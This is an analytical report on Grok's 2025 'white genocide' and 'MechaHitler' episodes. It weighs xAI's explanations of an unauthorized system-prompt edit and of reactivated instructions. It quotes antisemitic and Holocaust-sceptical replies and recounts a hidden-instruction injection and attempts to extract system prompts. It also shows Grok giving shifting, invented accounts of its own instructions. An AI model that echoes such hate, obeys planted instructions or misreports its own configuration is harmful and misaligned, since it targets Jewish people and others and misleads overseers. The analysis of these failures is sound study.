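# Why Grok posted about "white genocide" and "MechaHitler" in 2025: the competing explanations

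## What Grok posted in May and July 2025, and how its answers are produced

Grok is a chatbot that runs on large language models of the same name. xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded, first released it in November 2023. Musk also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and VentureBeat noted that X was a subsidiary of xAI by May 2025. Musk therefore controlled the model, the site where it posted and much of the text it drew on. In February 2026, xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

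On 14 May 2025, Grok's public replies on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball, cartoons and puppies. On 8 July, its replies praised Hitler and called the chatbot "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the May replies on an unauthorized edit and the July replies on a code update that had reactivated old instructions. Many outsiders suspected Musk, while others thought nobody had directed the model to answer this way. The dispute is about whether the outputs came from steering, in which someone deliberately changes a chatbot to push its answers in a chosen direction, or from loss of control, in which the people in charge neither want nor foresee its answers.

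### The public bot and the private app

People mainly use Grok through private chats, in the Grok app or behind the Grok icon on X, or through @grok, a bot account that replies publicly on X. A user who doubts a post writes something like "@grok is this true?" underneath it, and a reply appears in the thread, typically within seconds. These replies are often under 450 characters long, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a review by the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact.

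xAI sets the two up separately. xAI's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, lists one set of instructions for the chat assistant and another for the bot. Both episodes concern the reply bot. In July, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported, writing as thezvi in *No, Grok, No*, the private version behaved normally by all accounts while the public one did not. That is a useful fact to hold on to, since it suggests that something in the bot's own configuration or surroundings mattered, whatever else did.

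Many people asked Grok to check facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival bot, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 pairs of user prompts and Grok replies and found that users asked for verification or context in 54.4% of the prompts. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, so the notorious replies that people screenshotted were exceptions.

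### From tag to post

On the afternoon of 14 May, a Gizmodo reporter searched X for "puppy" and found a comedy writer's year-old National Pet Day post with a photo of his dog. The reporter replied "@grok is this true?", and Grok answered with a post about white genocide.

Between the tag and that answer, xAI's software collected several pieces of text into one long document, the context, and fed it to the model. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Each step amounts to drawing from

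P(next token | context, weights)

where the weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Chance plays some part in the draw. Otherwise, anyone who wants a different reply has to change the weights, change the context, or intervene after the text exists.

The weights come from training on an enormous body of text. X's help page says Grok was trained on publicly available data and on data sets that human reviewers, called "AI Tutors", check and curate. The bot ran on the Grok 3 model until Musk replaced it with Grok 4 on 9 July. Outsiders could not inspect Grok 3's weights during either episode, though xAI had released the weights of Grok-1, a much older model, in March 2024.

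Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, and it changes the weights too. According to the same help page, users' public posts and their conversations with Grok may be used for it. Doing it well takes a lot of work. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, an AI researcher who posts as "roon" says that shifting a model's politics would, as a base case, take thousands of examples of tasteful answers to touchy questions. Developers can also change a model's internals directly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a 2024 demonstration in which researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, found the internal "neurons" that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. The chatbot then brought up the bridge in everything, even advice on how to spend ten dollars. So an off-topic fixation like the one in May can come from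 changes to the model itself, but making them takes much more work than editing a paragraph of instructions.

The system prompt is a set of written instructions from the operator, which the software places before the user's message each time the model answers. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), for *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that companies can change a model's behaviour quickly with a new system prompt, without fully updating the model. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, responded that one employee had pushed the change and that the company had reverted it, Czopek reports.

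xAI began publishing its system prompts after the May episode. What the public sees is a copy, however, and the copy can be wrong. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison checked the instructions that xAI blamed for July against the published history and found that a key line had never appeared there. He described xAI's updating of the public files as a manual process.

The context can also include search results. Grok's software lets the model decide whether to search public X posts and the web before answering, so text written by strangers can enter the context. In February 2025, an X user named Fabian Stelzer posted a disguised instruction next to a nonsense keyword. Anyone who included the keyword in a question to Grok 3 got a haiku praising an AI software product. Willison, who describes the trick, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack.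 xAI also influences what the search adds to the context, because its engineers decide how the search works and which sources the model should trust.

Grok's input also includes the thread, which consists of the post in question, the replies above the tag and the user's own words. A user can ask a leading question and can also hide text in it. thezvi warns that messages to Grok may contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of an outrageous reply does not prove that the visible question produced it.

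Finally, a filter may check the finished text before it is posted. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the Grok account announced on the evening of 8 July that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A filter of that kind blocks some of the model's output without changing the model. X can also delete a reply after it is posted. The puppy answer had disappeared by 6:45 that evening, Eastern time.

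| Point of change | Who could change it in 2025 | Usual speed | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | xAI's training staff | Months | Only the model's behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | xAI's training staff | Days to weeks | Only the model's behaviour |
| System prompt | xAI staff with access to the prompt or to the code that assembles it | Minutes | From mid-May, a copy that xAI updated by hand |
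| Retrieved posts and pages | xAI, through its search settings; anyone who publishes | Minutes to hours | The public posts, but not the full set that the model received |
| Thread | The people writing in it | Immediately | The visible text |
| Filter and deletion | xAI and X | Minutes to hours | Missing replies |

### 14 May 2025

The off-topic replies drew wide notice on Wednesday 14 May, but it is a little less certain when they began. xAI later said that the edit it blamed was made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With 'White Genocide' Rants* reports that the replies started one day after the United States welcomed the first white South African refugees, which would mean Tuesday 13 May, but it gives no time for any reply from that day. It also cites NBC News, which counted more than 20 such posts under unrelated questions.

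Some of Grok's replies answered the question and then abruptly changed the subject to farm attacks in South Africa. When a user asked how many times the streaming service HBO Max had changed its name, Grok answered (twice since 2020) and then added a paragraph about the attacks. Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite, and it wrote about dropping weapons and building a base with one's squad before turning to the attacks. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, quote the Fortnite reply in full and the South African paragraph of the HBO one, and mention others that followed questions about software and pictures of scenery. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Sparks Uproar After Bizarre 'White Genocide' Rants* also mentions replies to questions about cartoons.

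Other replies did not address the question at all. When someone asked whether a post about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's pay was accurate, the reply did not mention baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, shared a photo she had taken at a dog show and asked whether it was true. The reply opened with a line about how controversial the claim of white genocide was. Golbeck told the Associated Press that the replies kept making nearly identical points, whereas chatbot output usually varies a good deal (published in The Star as *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa's racial politics?*, 2025).

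Those points were mostly attacks on white farmers; "Kill the Boer", an old anti-apartheid song whose title uses a word for a white farmer; and the view of courts and experts that the attacks are ordinary crime. Many of the replies disputed or hedged the white genocide claim, for which there is no evidence, although the episode is known for Grok promoting it. In the baseball reply, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and ended by noting that South African courts and officials had dismissed it as "imagined". In the HBO reply, it professed scepticism about "both narratives". Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noticed the same thing in a reply to a video of a kitten playing in a sink, where Grok lectured about white genocide but also stressed that the claim was highly contentious.

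Some replies were less careful. When a user asked where a photo had been taken, Grok's reply ended by advising that "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence is warranted" and recommending "voices like Musk". In a thread about a congressional hearing, a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spreads misinformation. According to *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025), the reply contained an equivocal paragraph on Kennedy, followed by a statement that Grok had instructions to accept white genocide as real. This statement is suggestive but weak evidence that such instructions existed. A model can repeat lines from its system prompt, which is part of its context, but it can just as fluently make up an instruction that fits what users are already saying.

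The episode lasted several hours. By late on 14 May, Grok's answers were back to normal and most of the stray replies had gone. When Fortune's reporters asked Grok directly about the claim on Thursday, it replied that there was no credible evidence. Another reply from the same period expressed scepticism about the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, on the grounds that numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives".

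### 4 to 8 July 2025

The July episode developed more slowly than the one in May. On Friday 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved, and over the holiday weekend users began to post answers that were more partisan than before. Asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok replied that it would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation and the need for reforms such as Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Asked the same about Republicans, it replied that electing more of them was not inherently bad. It cited Heritage again, but also included a warning from the Brookings Institution that Project 2025 risked overreach. thezvi also records a reply that described Musk's interactions with Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if Musk had written it.

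The "Jewish executives" replies began in a thread about films. A widely shared post claimed that enjoying movies becomes almost impossible "once you know". When a user asked what there was to know, Grok listed ideological bias, "anti-white stereotypes" and forced diversity. Another user asked whether a particular group was behind this. Grok named Jewish executives, claimed that they still dominate the leadership of the major studios, and said that unnamed critics believe this influences the content of films. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates that reply to 5 July. According to eWeek, Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic in an answer on the same subject a month earlier.

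On Saturday 5 July, Grok was already posting a familiar antisemitic trope. It was answering leading questions, but it stated the trope assertively and in its own voice. xAI later traced the July problems to a code update that went live two days after these posts, at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July.

Grok's posts on Tuesday 8 July were far worse. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently created to provoke people, had called the children who died when floods hit a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok's replies attacked the post, then pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase antisemites often use to point out Jewish names. In one thread, Grok claimed that the woman in a screenshot from a video was "Steinberg". *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, traced what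 looked like the same video to a TikTok post from as early as 2021 and found no sign that the woman was connected to the account.

When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok's answers became more explicit. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reproduces one that presented a link between Ashkenazi Jewish surnames and "radical leftists" as "empirical observation". Another listed more names of the supposed type, including Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, an immigration policy analyst, noted on X that Grok had used the phrase hundreds of times.

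By then far-right users had noticed. Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, posted in delight, and under his post someone asked the bot to pick a figure from the last century to handle "this problem", meaning Jewish people. After a few words about anti-white hate, the bot answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and sending them to camps, and recommended the approach for its thoroughness. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded the bot into endorsing a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives, some about real people.

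"MechaHitler" is a villain in the video game Wolfenstein. According to headlines, Grok proclaimed itself MechaHitler, which thezvi considered a stretch, "but only a bit". The name seems to have come up in reply to a question that asked Grok to choose between two insulting titles, but the reply embraced it enthusiastically. A later reply described the choice as "pure satire".

Grok also posted abuse in other languages. Maginative reports that it made offensive comments about Polish politicians and insulted President Erdogan of Turkey. Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

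The bot stopped giving text answers on Tuesday afternoon. For a while it responded only with images, and then those stopped too. This timing fits fairly well with xAI's account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that the faulty update was live for 16 hours. Counting from 11 PM Pacific, that period ended at about 6 PM Eastern the next day. Around then, the account called its earlier output "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. The announcement about removing posts and banning hate speech followed at about 7 PM.

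Most of this record consists of screenshots that people chose because they were shocking, from conversations in which users could try as often as they liked. Deletions have removed much of the surrounding material. The replies that week also didn't all have the same political slant. thezvi observes that in other threads Grok was still saying that Trump had gutted the National Weather Service. In May almost any question could set off the same few talking points, while in July the replies depended heavily on who was asking and what they and others had already written in the thread.

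### Three explanations

Owner instruction is the explanation that Musk, or staff carrying out his known wishes, ordered the change that caused the posts. It could be true even if Musk did not want the particular sentences Grok posted.

A rogue edit is a change that an employee makes to the instructions without permission, even if the owner would like the content of the change.

Emergent drift is the explanation that training, context or both led the model to go well beyond what anyone had asked. Someone may have made a modest request, such as telling the bot to worry less about giving offence, and the model then took it further than anyone had specified.

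These explanations answer different questions: who wanted a change, whether the person who made it had permission, and how far the result went beyond the request. Any two of them, or all three, can be true together, though commentators often treat them as rivals. For July, thezvi thinks Musk probably did want something objectionable from Grok but certainly did not want this. xAI's explanation for July, that old instructions were reactivated, is also compatible with a combination in which staff had once written the instructions, a code update restored them by accident, and Grok went further than the staff had intended. The May edit could be a combination too, since an employee who acted without permission may have been trying to give Musk what he was known to want.

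## xAI's account of May: an unauthorized edit

xAI explained the South Africa replies in one post on X, on the evening of Thursday 15 May, about 39 hours after the edit that it blamed. Reporters had been asking for more than a day, Platformer noted, and the company had ignored them. The post is short, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints it in full.

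### What xAI stated

According to xAI, someone changed the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. (xAI wrote "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the edit may have been at about 4:15 AM local time.) The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI said the change violated its internal policies and "core values", and that whoever made it bypassed code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live.

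xAI did not mention South Africa, white genocide or Musk. It did not quite state that an employee made the change either, though it implied as much by promising to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The "rogue employee" of headlines such as WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* is not xAI's phrase. Grok used it that evening, in a joking reply to a user who had asked whether it was in timeout.

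The company promised three reforms:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, starting that day, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

DiResta was drafting a call for this kind of openness when the post appeared. She thought publishing the prompts could be a good step or "transparency theater" that would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose manual adjustments to a model after training and to keep audit trails of outputs, neither of which xAI offered. Outsiders could see that prompts had appeared on GitHub, but the new checks were harder to see. In July a group of senators and representatives was still asking xAI which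 checks it had introduced, in a letter that the Office of Senator Hickenlooper published as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

### What an edited prompt explains

Several outsiders had reached similar conclusions before xAI posted anything. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suggested to the technology news site 404 Media that xAI might be putting text about white genocide in front of whatever users sent. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told the same site that, if so, xAI had released the change without enough testing. *The Grok 'White Genocide' Incident Shows How AI Can Become a Propaganda Machine* (Molloy, 2025) quotes both. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), Golbeck, the computer scientist with the dog-show photo, concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended.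 The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug from a recent patch.

An edit to the system prompt takes effect with the next reply, for all users and whatever they ask. The model then has to answer the user's question and also follow the instruction. The reply about HBO's name changes reads like an attempt to do these one after the other.

An instruction in the system prompt, repeated with every reply, also explains why Grok returned to the subject after users complained. Molloy writes that it would briefly apologize and then start again. In one reply, it acknowledged that the discussion had been about Max Scherzer's baseball earnings, called its digression a mistake, and went on: "Regarding white genocide in South Africa, it's a polarizing claim". Grok could respond to the complaint because it was in the thread, but users could not remove text from the system prompt by posting there.

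Grok's off-topic answers shared a single subject, which also fits xAI's account of an edited prompt. Search results could have put South Africa into some of the answers, but a kitten in a sink, a baseball salary and a request to talk like a pirate have no obvious search results in common. Retraining the model would have been much slower. Platformer cites two computer scientists who said that someone who wanted to change a bot's output extremely quickly, with no regard for the effect on the rest of the system, would edit the system prompt.

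The replies' quick end is weaker evidence of a prompt edit than their sudden start. If a paragraph in the prompt caused them, deleting it would have stopped them at once. But xAI could also have fixed a problem in the model's weights quickly by switching back to an earlier version.

xAI's start time is the part of the account that outsiders could most easily have proved wrong. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with first documenting the behaviour on 14 May, which is consistent with an edit made early that morning. The Daily Beast's account implies a start on 13 May, which is not. X builds the time of posting into the number in each post's link, so one authentic link to an off-topic reply from before 3:15 AM would have been enough to refute the company. No one seems to have produced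 one.

On the public evidence, a prompt edit is the most likely cause of the South Africa replies, though the theory was already circulating when xAI confirmed it. The company and its critics agree on how the change reached the model, but not on who made it.

### The precedent of February 2025

xAI had told a similar story three months earlier. In February, about a week after the company released Grok 3, users asked the chatbot who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its "thought process". The answers revealed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek recounts.

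Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed on X that the line was real. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI, a rival that Musk had cofounded and later fallen out with, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin wrote that xAI reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, that "Elon was not involved at any point", and that the system had worked as it should. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, adds that only days before, users had got Grok to answer that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it. An employee who wanted to protect the two men from Grok's answers would therefore have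 had that patch as a recent precedent.

In another post he later deleted, Babuschkin complained that a critic was making too much of one employee's change. He wrote that xAI deliberately did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves the post's text.

The February episode, which xAI had already admitted to, makes the company's account of May much easier to believe. It shows that one person at xAI could put a politically loaded line into the live prompt without approval, and that other people could find it there.

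The February incident also means that xAI had three months' warning. In May the company wrote of an "existing" review process. Either it had introduced the process after February and someone got round it within weeks, or it already had one in February that staff could ignore. xAI did not say which. In February a cofounder had described the employee's background and motive and denied that Musk was involved, but the May post contained no such details or denial. DiResta pointed out that this was the second "lone wolf" explanation (Grok's phrase), and both supposed lone wolves had pushed the bot towards answers that Musk would probably have liked.

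Events after February also show the limits of publishing prompts. When Nolan tried the same questions after xAI removed the line, Grok readily answered that Musk amplified disinformation. The Decoder reports that in April tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other undisclosed adjustment. The change in answers does not prove that anyone meant to protect Musk, but publishing the prompts would not have revealed it. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more transparency about such controls.

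### What xAI left out

xAI identified no one, and VentureBeat noted that it gave no technical detail about what had changed or how the change had passed the approval process. It did not publish the text of the edit. The prompts that it began to post on GitHub were the ones in use after the incident, so the public could read the instructions that remained but not the ones that had caused the trouble. In February it had been the other way round: users had the offending line before the company had commented at all.

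xAI was also precise about when the edit began but gave no time for its end. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025), an agency report, has the modification "reversed", and The Decoder has the prompt back in its previous version, but neither gives an hour. Newsday puts the fixes on Wednesday, which agrees with what users saw.

The missing text matters because "a specific response" does not describe the replies very well. If someone ordered Grok to assert that a white genocide was happening, its replies mostly did not do so. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About White Genocide* preserves the reply under the puppy photo. That reply cites high murder figures from AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, and much lower ones from the police. It continues "I'm skeptical of both sides" and ends by calling the truth unclear.

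One plausible reason is the rest of the prompt. Newsday reports that the instructions on GitHub on Thursday told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model already instructed to be skeptical, and then instructed to treat one claim as true, might well produce paragraphs like these. But without seeing the edit, nobody outside xAI can tell whether its author asked for an endorsement, a balanced mention, or an answer to be given only when someone asked about South Africa.

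### The instruction that Grok recited

The company had not released the text of the edit, so people asked Grok for it. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to produce what it presented as the "verbatim" wording of its system prompt. Landymore quotes the passage in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. It told Grok to take the "white genocide" narrative as fact and to regard both farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. Grok was to acknowledge that the issue was complex but ensure its responses reflected this perspective, "even if the query is unrelated". Grok also said the text had gone into its system on Wednesday.

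This would explain nearly everything about Grok's replies, including the irrelevance, the recurring song, and even the hedging. But anyone who had read a dozen of those replies could have worked backwards to write the same paragraph, and so could a language model. Tufekci herself warned that it might be a hallucination.

People do extract genuine prompts by asking for them, and the line from February was genuine. But a model answers by generating probable text, and the probable text after a request for hidden instructions is a set of instructions, whether or not the context contains any to copy. A reader cannot tell from the output alone whether the instructions were copied or invented.

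Grok could also search X, where people were already discussing the theory. In a report carried by CNBC Africa, CNBC journalists got the "instructed" answer through several accounts, in one case by asking, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" Grok's responses cited X users' posts and news stories about its behaviour, and concluded that the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment". In those sessions Grok was at least partly repeating the public's suspicions. The Wednesday date in Tufekci's session probably also came from somewhere other than the system prompt, which normally contains the current instructions and no record of when anyone added them.

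Grok's explanations also kept changing. By Thursday morning, it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote any such thing. A reader's comment on Molloy's newsletter, The Present Age (2025), reproduces a session in which Grok denied that xAI had given any directive and attributed the replies to an "over-weighted subset of training data". After xAI's statement, it attributed them to a rogue employee instead. When Marlow Stern of Rolling Stone asked whether that employee was Musk, Grok replied that this was unlikely because the boss would not need to sneak around. The argument is reasonable, but it was not based on inside knowledge, since Grok could not see xAI's access records.

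Even so, the instruction Grok recited deserves some weight. In the Robert F. Kennedy Jr. thread, which Thompson reported, Grok made the statement without being asked about its instructions, so no leading question produced it. The statement had the same two parts as Tufekci's text: accept white genocide as real, and treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. Both parts appeared again when Nolan and Smith asked Grok to account for the HBO reply. This repetition would be expected if Grok were reading the same sentence each time, but also if it were finding screenshots of its earlier "confession", which had spread widely by then. Landymore could not verify all of the screenshots.

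Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, doubted that the recited wording was real but thought Grok had pieced together roughly what happened. He suspected that the instruction reached Grok through a separate, hidden text called a "Post Analysis". He is probably right about the gist, which fits both the replies and xAI's description. The exact words remain unconfirmed, so arguments that depend on a phrase such as "even if the query is unrelated" may rest on wording that never existed.

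Several users could have gathered better evidence on the day by asking Grok neutrally, in separate sessions with search turned off, to repeat the text above their message. If they had all received the same wording before any version of it was circulating, Grok would probably not have invented it. Neighbouring lines that matched the prompt xAI published a day later would have strengthened the case. Search would have to be off because Grok could otherwise repeat a prompt it had found online. In July, Willison could not rule this out for a prompt that someone had extracted from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of the next model. xAI could have settled the question of wording at any time by releasing the edit.

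### The Holocaust reply of 15 May

Grok's answer about the Holocaust is also awkward for xAI's account. According to Calcalist, a user asked, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" Grok attributed the figure of six million to records "often cited by mainstream sources" and expressed scepticism "without primary evidence". Such evidence is abundant and includes the Nazis' own records. The same answer called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide.

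News reports disagree about the date of the reply. Futurism (2025) places it over the weekend, while Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) places it on Thursday. The letter from members of Congress links to the reply, and the number in the link shows that it was posted at about 7:01 AM Pacific on Thursday 15 May. That is nearly 28 hours after the edit and 11 hours before xAI's statement, which the same method dates to about 6:08 PM.

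The off-topic replies had stopped by the time Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Nolan and Smith's article, time-stamped about an hour after that reply, quotes Grok's answer from the same day that no credible evidence supported the white genocide claim. So whatever xAI did to fix the South Africa problem seems to have been in place already.

Grok's own explanations were again inconsistent. In a reply on Friday, quoted by Mediaite, Grok blamed its scepticism on the unauthorized change of 14 May, saying that the change had made it "question mainstream narratives" and that xAI had corrected it by 15 May. Futurism found one reply that described the Holocaust answer as "nuanced, not skeptical" and another that blamed it on a programming error and a rogue employee. The Decoder noted that xAI did not clarify whether the edit was responsible. The members of Congress wrote in July that xAI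 had blamed the Holocaust comment on the unauthorized modification, but the xAI post they linked to does not mention the Holocaust. They appear to have mistaken Grok's explanation for xAI's.

The Decoder thought one edit could have caused both the "white genocide" posts and the Holocaust doubt, since Grok had reportedly been instructed to doubt mainstream narratives in general and might have applied this to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. In that case, the edit must have been broader than the one xAI described, and the general part must have stayed in place for some hours after the South African part was gone, perhaps because the first repair was incomplete. The sentences that Landymore quotes from Tufekci's session contain no such general instruction. An instruction to accept one fringe claim might also make a model more likely to accept others, but only while the instruction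 remains in its context.

A simpler possible explanation is the prompt that xAI published that evening as its approved instructions. It told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer to mainstream authority, and the Holocaust reply uses almost the same vocabulary. If that line was already in force in the morning, which is likely if xAI had merely restored the earlier prompt, no rogue edit is needed to explain the reply. The evidence is thin because it consists of a single reply, and chance affects every answer a model gives. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources.

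Judging by the timing and wording, the standing prompt looks like the more likely cause of the Holocaust reply. If so, xAI's account holds for the South Africa posts, but the Holocaust reply followed instructions the company had approved. If the edit caused both, it went well beyond a specific response on one political topic, and xAI described it too narrowly.

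## xAI's account of July: old instructions switched back on

xAI explained the May replies once and left it at that. It explained the July replies three times in four days, and each time it put the fault somewhere else.

### From the first notice to the full statement

xAI first explained the posts in one sentence of a notice that the Grok account posted at about 7 PM Eastern on Tuesday 8 July. According to the text Axios reprints, xAI announced the removals and the new filter, then wrote that it was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". Taken literally, this attributes the problem to Grok's training, and so to its weights. But the sentence may have been boilerplate, since xAI later said its staff had noticed the problem only that morning.

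Musk gave the second explanation on Wednesday 9 July. In a reply to a user, quoted by Engadget, he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and was therefore open to manipulation. He now blamed how Grok responded to users, and partly the users themselves. He did not explain why Grok had become so much more compliant within a week.

In its full statement, xAI (2025) blamed a software update that had fed old instructions to the bot, and called this cause "independent of the underlying language model". xAI released the statement late on Friday 11 July according to Engadget, or early on Saturday according to Gold in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

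The posts appeared under Grok's name, and Grok's explanations of its own behavior are very weak evidence. But Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*, took them to be an official company statement rather than chatbot output. Ha also noted, correctly, that they echo Musk. They can be read as adding to his remark that users manipulated Grok, by explaining that the old instructions had made it easy to manipulate. This account is harder to reconcile with the 8 July notice, which referred to training, or with Musk's 12 July remark, reported by Maginative, blaming the foundation model.

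### The discarded instructions

The software that assembles Grok's context, which xAI describes as "upstream" of the bot, can under certain conditions add instructions beyond those in the system prompt. The company wrote that at about 11 PM Pacific on Monday 7 July, an update to this software "triggered an unintended action" that appended a set of deprecated instructions. Deprecated instructions are ones that programmers no longer rely on but may not have deleted. Large programs often contain such leftovers, and a change elsewhere can bring them back without anyone opening the file that contains them.

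So nobody needed to edit the system prompt, which xAI had promised in May to guard with extra checks. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update, or whether it had gone through the tests described in the same statement, in which staff try the bot's prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X". The public copy of the prompt would not have revealed the added instructions either. Lawler points out in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that they are separate from the lines, including one about "politically incorrect" claims, that xAI had put into the published prompt a day earlier.

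xAI listed eleven added instructions. Six of them concerned Grok's character and what it should write about:

- Mention any news, backstory or world event related to the post.
- Avoid obvious remarks and simple reactions.
- Be a "maximally based and truth seeking AI", with jokes where appropriate. ("Based" is internet slang, common on the right, for voicing an opinion without caring who disapproves.)
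- Tell it like it is, and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Be extremely sceptical, do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media, and hold to truth-seeking and neutrality.
- Do not promise users any action, such as making a post or changing their account.

The other five stood under the heading "Formatting":

- Understand the tone, context and language of the post, and reflect them.
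- Reply like a human, be engaging, and do not repeat what the post already contains.
- Leave out links and citations.
- Mark guesses as guesses and give reasons for them.
- Reply in the language of the post.

Some of the instructions were fairly recent. The line about scepticism closely matches one in the prompt that xAI had published as its approved instructions on 15 May, less than two months earlier. Other parts have no public history, as Willison found when he looked for one of the key lines. xAI did not say who had written the set, when the bot had last used it, or why staff had dropped it. That history matters because if all eleven lines had once run on the live bot without making it praise Hitler, something else must have been different in July, such as the model, the rest of the prompt or the users.

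xAI said the old instructions were active for 16 hours, until it disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM Pacific on Tuesday. It said it did so because of "increased abusive usage of @grok". Staff had noticed bad replies that morning, so if xAI meant morning in California, the bot stayed online for at least three hours after they knew.

### How three lines could make Grok copy a thread

xAI then tried to find out which of the added lines had done the damage. It reported "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, staff would remove one part of the instructions at a time and check whether the bad replies stop. xAI named three lines as the culprits.

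An instruction in a prompt is text in the model's context that makes some replies more likely and others less likely. The software doesn't enforce it as a rule, so it can have effects that its author never thought of. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in the report that Michigan Public carried.

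The instruction not to be afraid to offend the politically correct probably changes little in most threads. But when a post blames Jews for something, a chatbot usually refuses to answer or corrects the claim, and the people in the thread would call that politically correct. The instruction makes this kind of reply less likely and a blunt one more likely.

The line about tone told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and to "reflect that in your response". Its author probably wanted Grok to answer jokes with jokes. But the line makes no exception for hateful threads, and because it covers context as well as tone, a model can read it as an instruction to reflect the thread's assumptions too.

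The line about replying "just like a human" also included instructions to "keep it engaging" and not to repeat information from the original post. The ban on repetition may do more harm than it seems to. If a thread already contains an insinuation, a reply that has to be lively and add something new can either dispute it or take it further, and the other two lines discourage disputing it.

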